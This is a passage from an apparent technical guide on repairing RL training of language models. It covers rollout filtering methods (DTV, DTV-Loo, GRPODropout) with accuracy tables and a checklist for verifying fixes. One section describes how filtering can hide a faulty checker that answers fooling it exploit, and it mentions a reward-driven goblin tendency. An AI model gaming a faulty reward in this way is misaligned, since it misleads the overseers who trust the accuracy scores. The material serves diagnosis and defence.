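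*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DTV, a method that doesn't need worked solutions. DTV compares each rollout's gradient with the average gradient of its batch and drops the rollouts whose gradients point the other way, on the assumption that the majority is right.

A rollout's own gradient is part of that average, so a faulty rollout with a large gradient can raise its own score enough to be kept. A variant called DTV-Loo leaves the rollout's own gradient out of the average. In the earlier example, A had a gradient of 1.0 and the faulty B had −1.5. If the buffer holds one of each, the filter keeps B and drops A under the ordinary score. Under DTV-Loo, both score −1.5 and the filter drops both. With three As and one B, DTV-Loo gives each A 0.17 and B −1.5, so the filter drops only B.

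The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on GSM8K. In one version, they corrupted the reward rankings in about a fifth of the groups. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The model scored 47.2 per cent before training.

| Method | Correct rewards | Corrupted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 48.3% (0.8) | 47.3% (0.9) |
| Drop a random 5% | 52.1% (3.4) | 41.0% (20.3) |
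| Drop a random 10% | 45.1% (11.8) | 51.3% (4.3) |
| DTV | 54.8% (0.8) | 54.1% (1.4) |
| DTV-Loo | 54.2% (1.4) | 52.3% (1.0) |

On harder competition problems, DTV-Loo raised accuracy from 10.6 to 13.3 per cent, while DTV lowered it to 9.2 per cent. These results come from only one training run per method, so the differences could be due to chance.

Developers can also use influence scores to choose training data in advance. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) estimates the influence of each data point from rollouts collected beforehand, then trains on the most influential 10 per cent at each stage. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 2.66 times as many training steps with the full dataset. Selecting data this way saves computing time, but it is not a repair, because the unselected data is not necessarily faulty.

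### How filtering can mislead

Filtering out records of failure can prevent an agent from learning from them, as probably happened when Irfan and colleagues left the bad experiences out of their driving agent's replay. Rege describes an agent that tries the worse of two options and gets no reward. The record looks harmful on a fixed log, but training on it steers the agent towards the better option on its next try. This example applies to methods that compare each reward with an average, such as PPO and GRPO, but not to Rege's own two-option model, where a reward of zero causes no update.

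GRPO also needs failures as a comparison for successes. If a filter removes all the wrong answers in a group before GRPO computes advantages, the remaining answers all get an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Filtering can also hide a faulty reward. Suppose a checker accepts some wrong answers. Honest answers have a gradient of 1.0, and answers that fool the checker have a gradient of −1.5. While fewer than 40 per cent of the answers in a batch fool the checker, the average gradient is positive and the filter removes those answers. Accuracy improves, so nobody has a reason to inspect the checker. Above 40 per cent, the average gradient is negative and the filter removes the honest answers instead. Engineers should therefore save everything the filter drops and count the dropped records by task and by part of the reward. A cluster of dropped records in one task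 would point to a broken checker.

An improved score is weak evidence that a diagnosis was correct. DTV beat plain GRPO by 6.8 percentage points with corrupted rewards and by 6.6 points with correct ones, so most of its benefit probably did not come from removing corrupted rankings. With correct rewards, even dropping a random 5 per cent of rollouts beat plain GRPO by 3.8 points.

Deleting good data can also help. *GRPODropout* (2026) removes some correct rollouts that the model already considers very likely and readjusts the advantages of the rest. This improved on GRPO across three model sizes and ten benchmarks, perhaps partly because the model's answers stay more varied. The deleted rollouts were not faulty, so an improvement after deleting data does not prove that the data was faulty.

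### Verifying the repair

1. Express the symptom as a number before making the repair, then rerun the unrepaired training to check that the symptom appears. Nautiyal required the planted word in more than 10 per cent of test answers before counting the behaviour as learned. If a symptom appears in only half of unrepaired runs, three repaired runs in a row will lack it by chance one time in eight.
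2. Start the repaired and unrepaired runs from the same checkpoint and give them the same amount of training, since extra training alone may remove the symptom. If the repair deletes records, add a control that deletes the same number of random records from the same stage of training.
3. Use several seeds for every version, including the random control. In Jia and colleagues' test with corrupted rewards, dropping a random 5 per cent gave a standard error of about 9 percentage points even with five seeds. That is more than DTV's whole advantage over plain GRPO.
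4. Measure the symptom on new episodes or prompts. After correcting a reward, score both agents with the corrected version, because returns under the old and new rewards are not comparable. If a learned model supplies the reward, use a different one for the test. Both toxicity experiments did this, training with one classifier and testing with another.
5. Test behaviour that the repair should have left alone. *RL-IF* compared the text from RINSE and from standard training at equal toxicity, using a separate language model to judge fluency. RINSE's text was at least as fluent and varied, so the model had not become less toxic by writing repetitive nonsense.
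6. Put the fault back into the repaired set-up and train again. If the symptom returns, the diagnosis is much more likely to be right.
7. Search for the fault in other datasets, saved buffers and models that are already in training.

The last step is easy to forget when the symptom has disappeared from the model in use. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, but OpenAI attributes the fall to retiring the personality, so it is not evidence that the model itself had lost the tendency. The repair came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees noticed its tendency to mention goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. After finding a faulty reward, an engineer should therefore list every dataset that contains rollouts trained with it and every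 model that has started learning from those datasets, then decide which models to restart.
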